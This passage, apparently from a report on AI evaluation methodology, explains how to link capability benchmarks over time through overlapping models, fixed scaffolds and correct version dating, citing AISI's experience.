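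Linking tests through an overlapping set of models requires the older models to be available. Peters had to leave out GPT-4 and early Gemini and Claude models because their developers had withdrawn them, and he suggested that developers give safety researchers access to archived versions. An open-weight model is useful in the overlapping set because nobody can withdraw it, but it may be too weak to get a middling score on the hardest new test, so the set also needs stronger models.

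The scaffold has to stay the same too. When AISI improved its scaffold for one model, the model reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens it had needed before. If an evaluator introduces a new scaffold and a new benchmark together, the scaffold's effect will look like progress by the models. To change both, the evaluator should first run the overlapping models on both benchmarks with the old scaffold, then repeat the runs with the new scaffold.

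Each point on the trend should carry the date of the model version tested, because different versions can share a name. AISI tested later versions of some pre-2025 models but plotted them at their original release dates, which makes the early models look more capable than they were and progress look slower.
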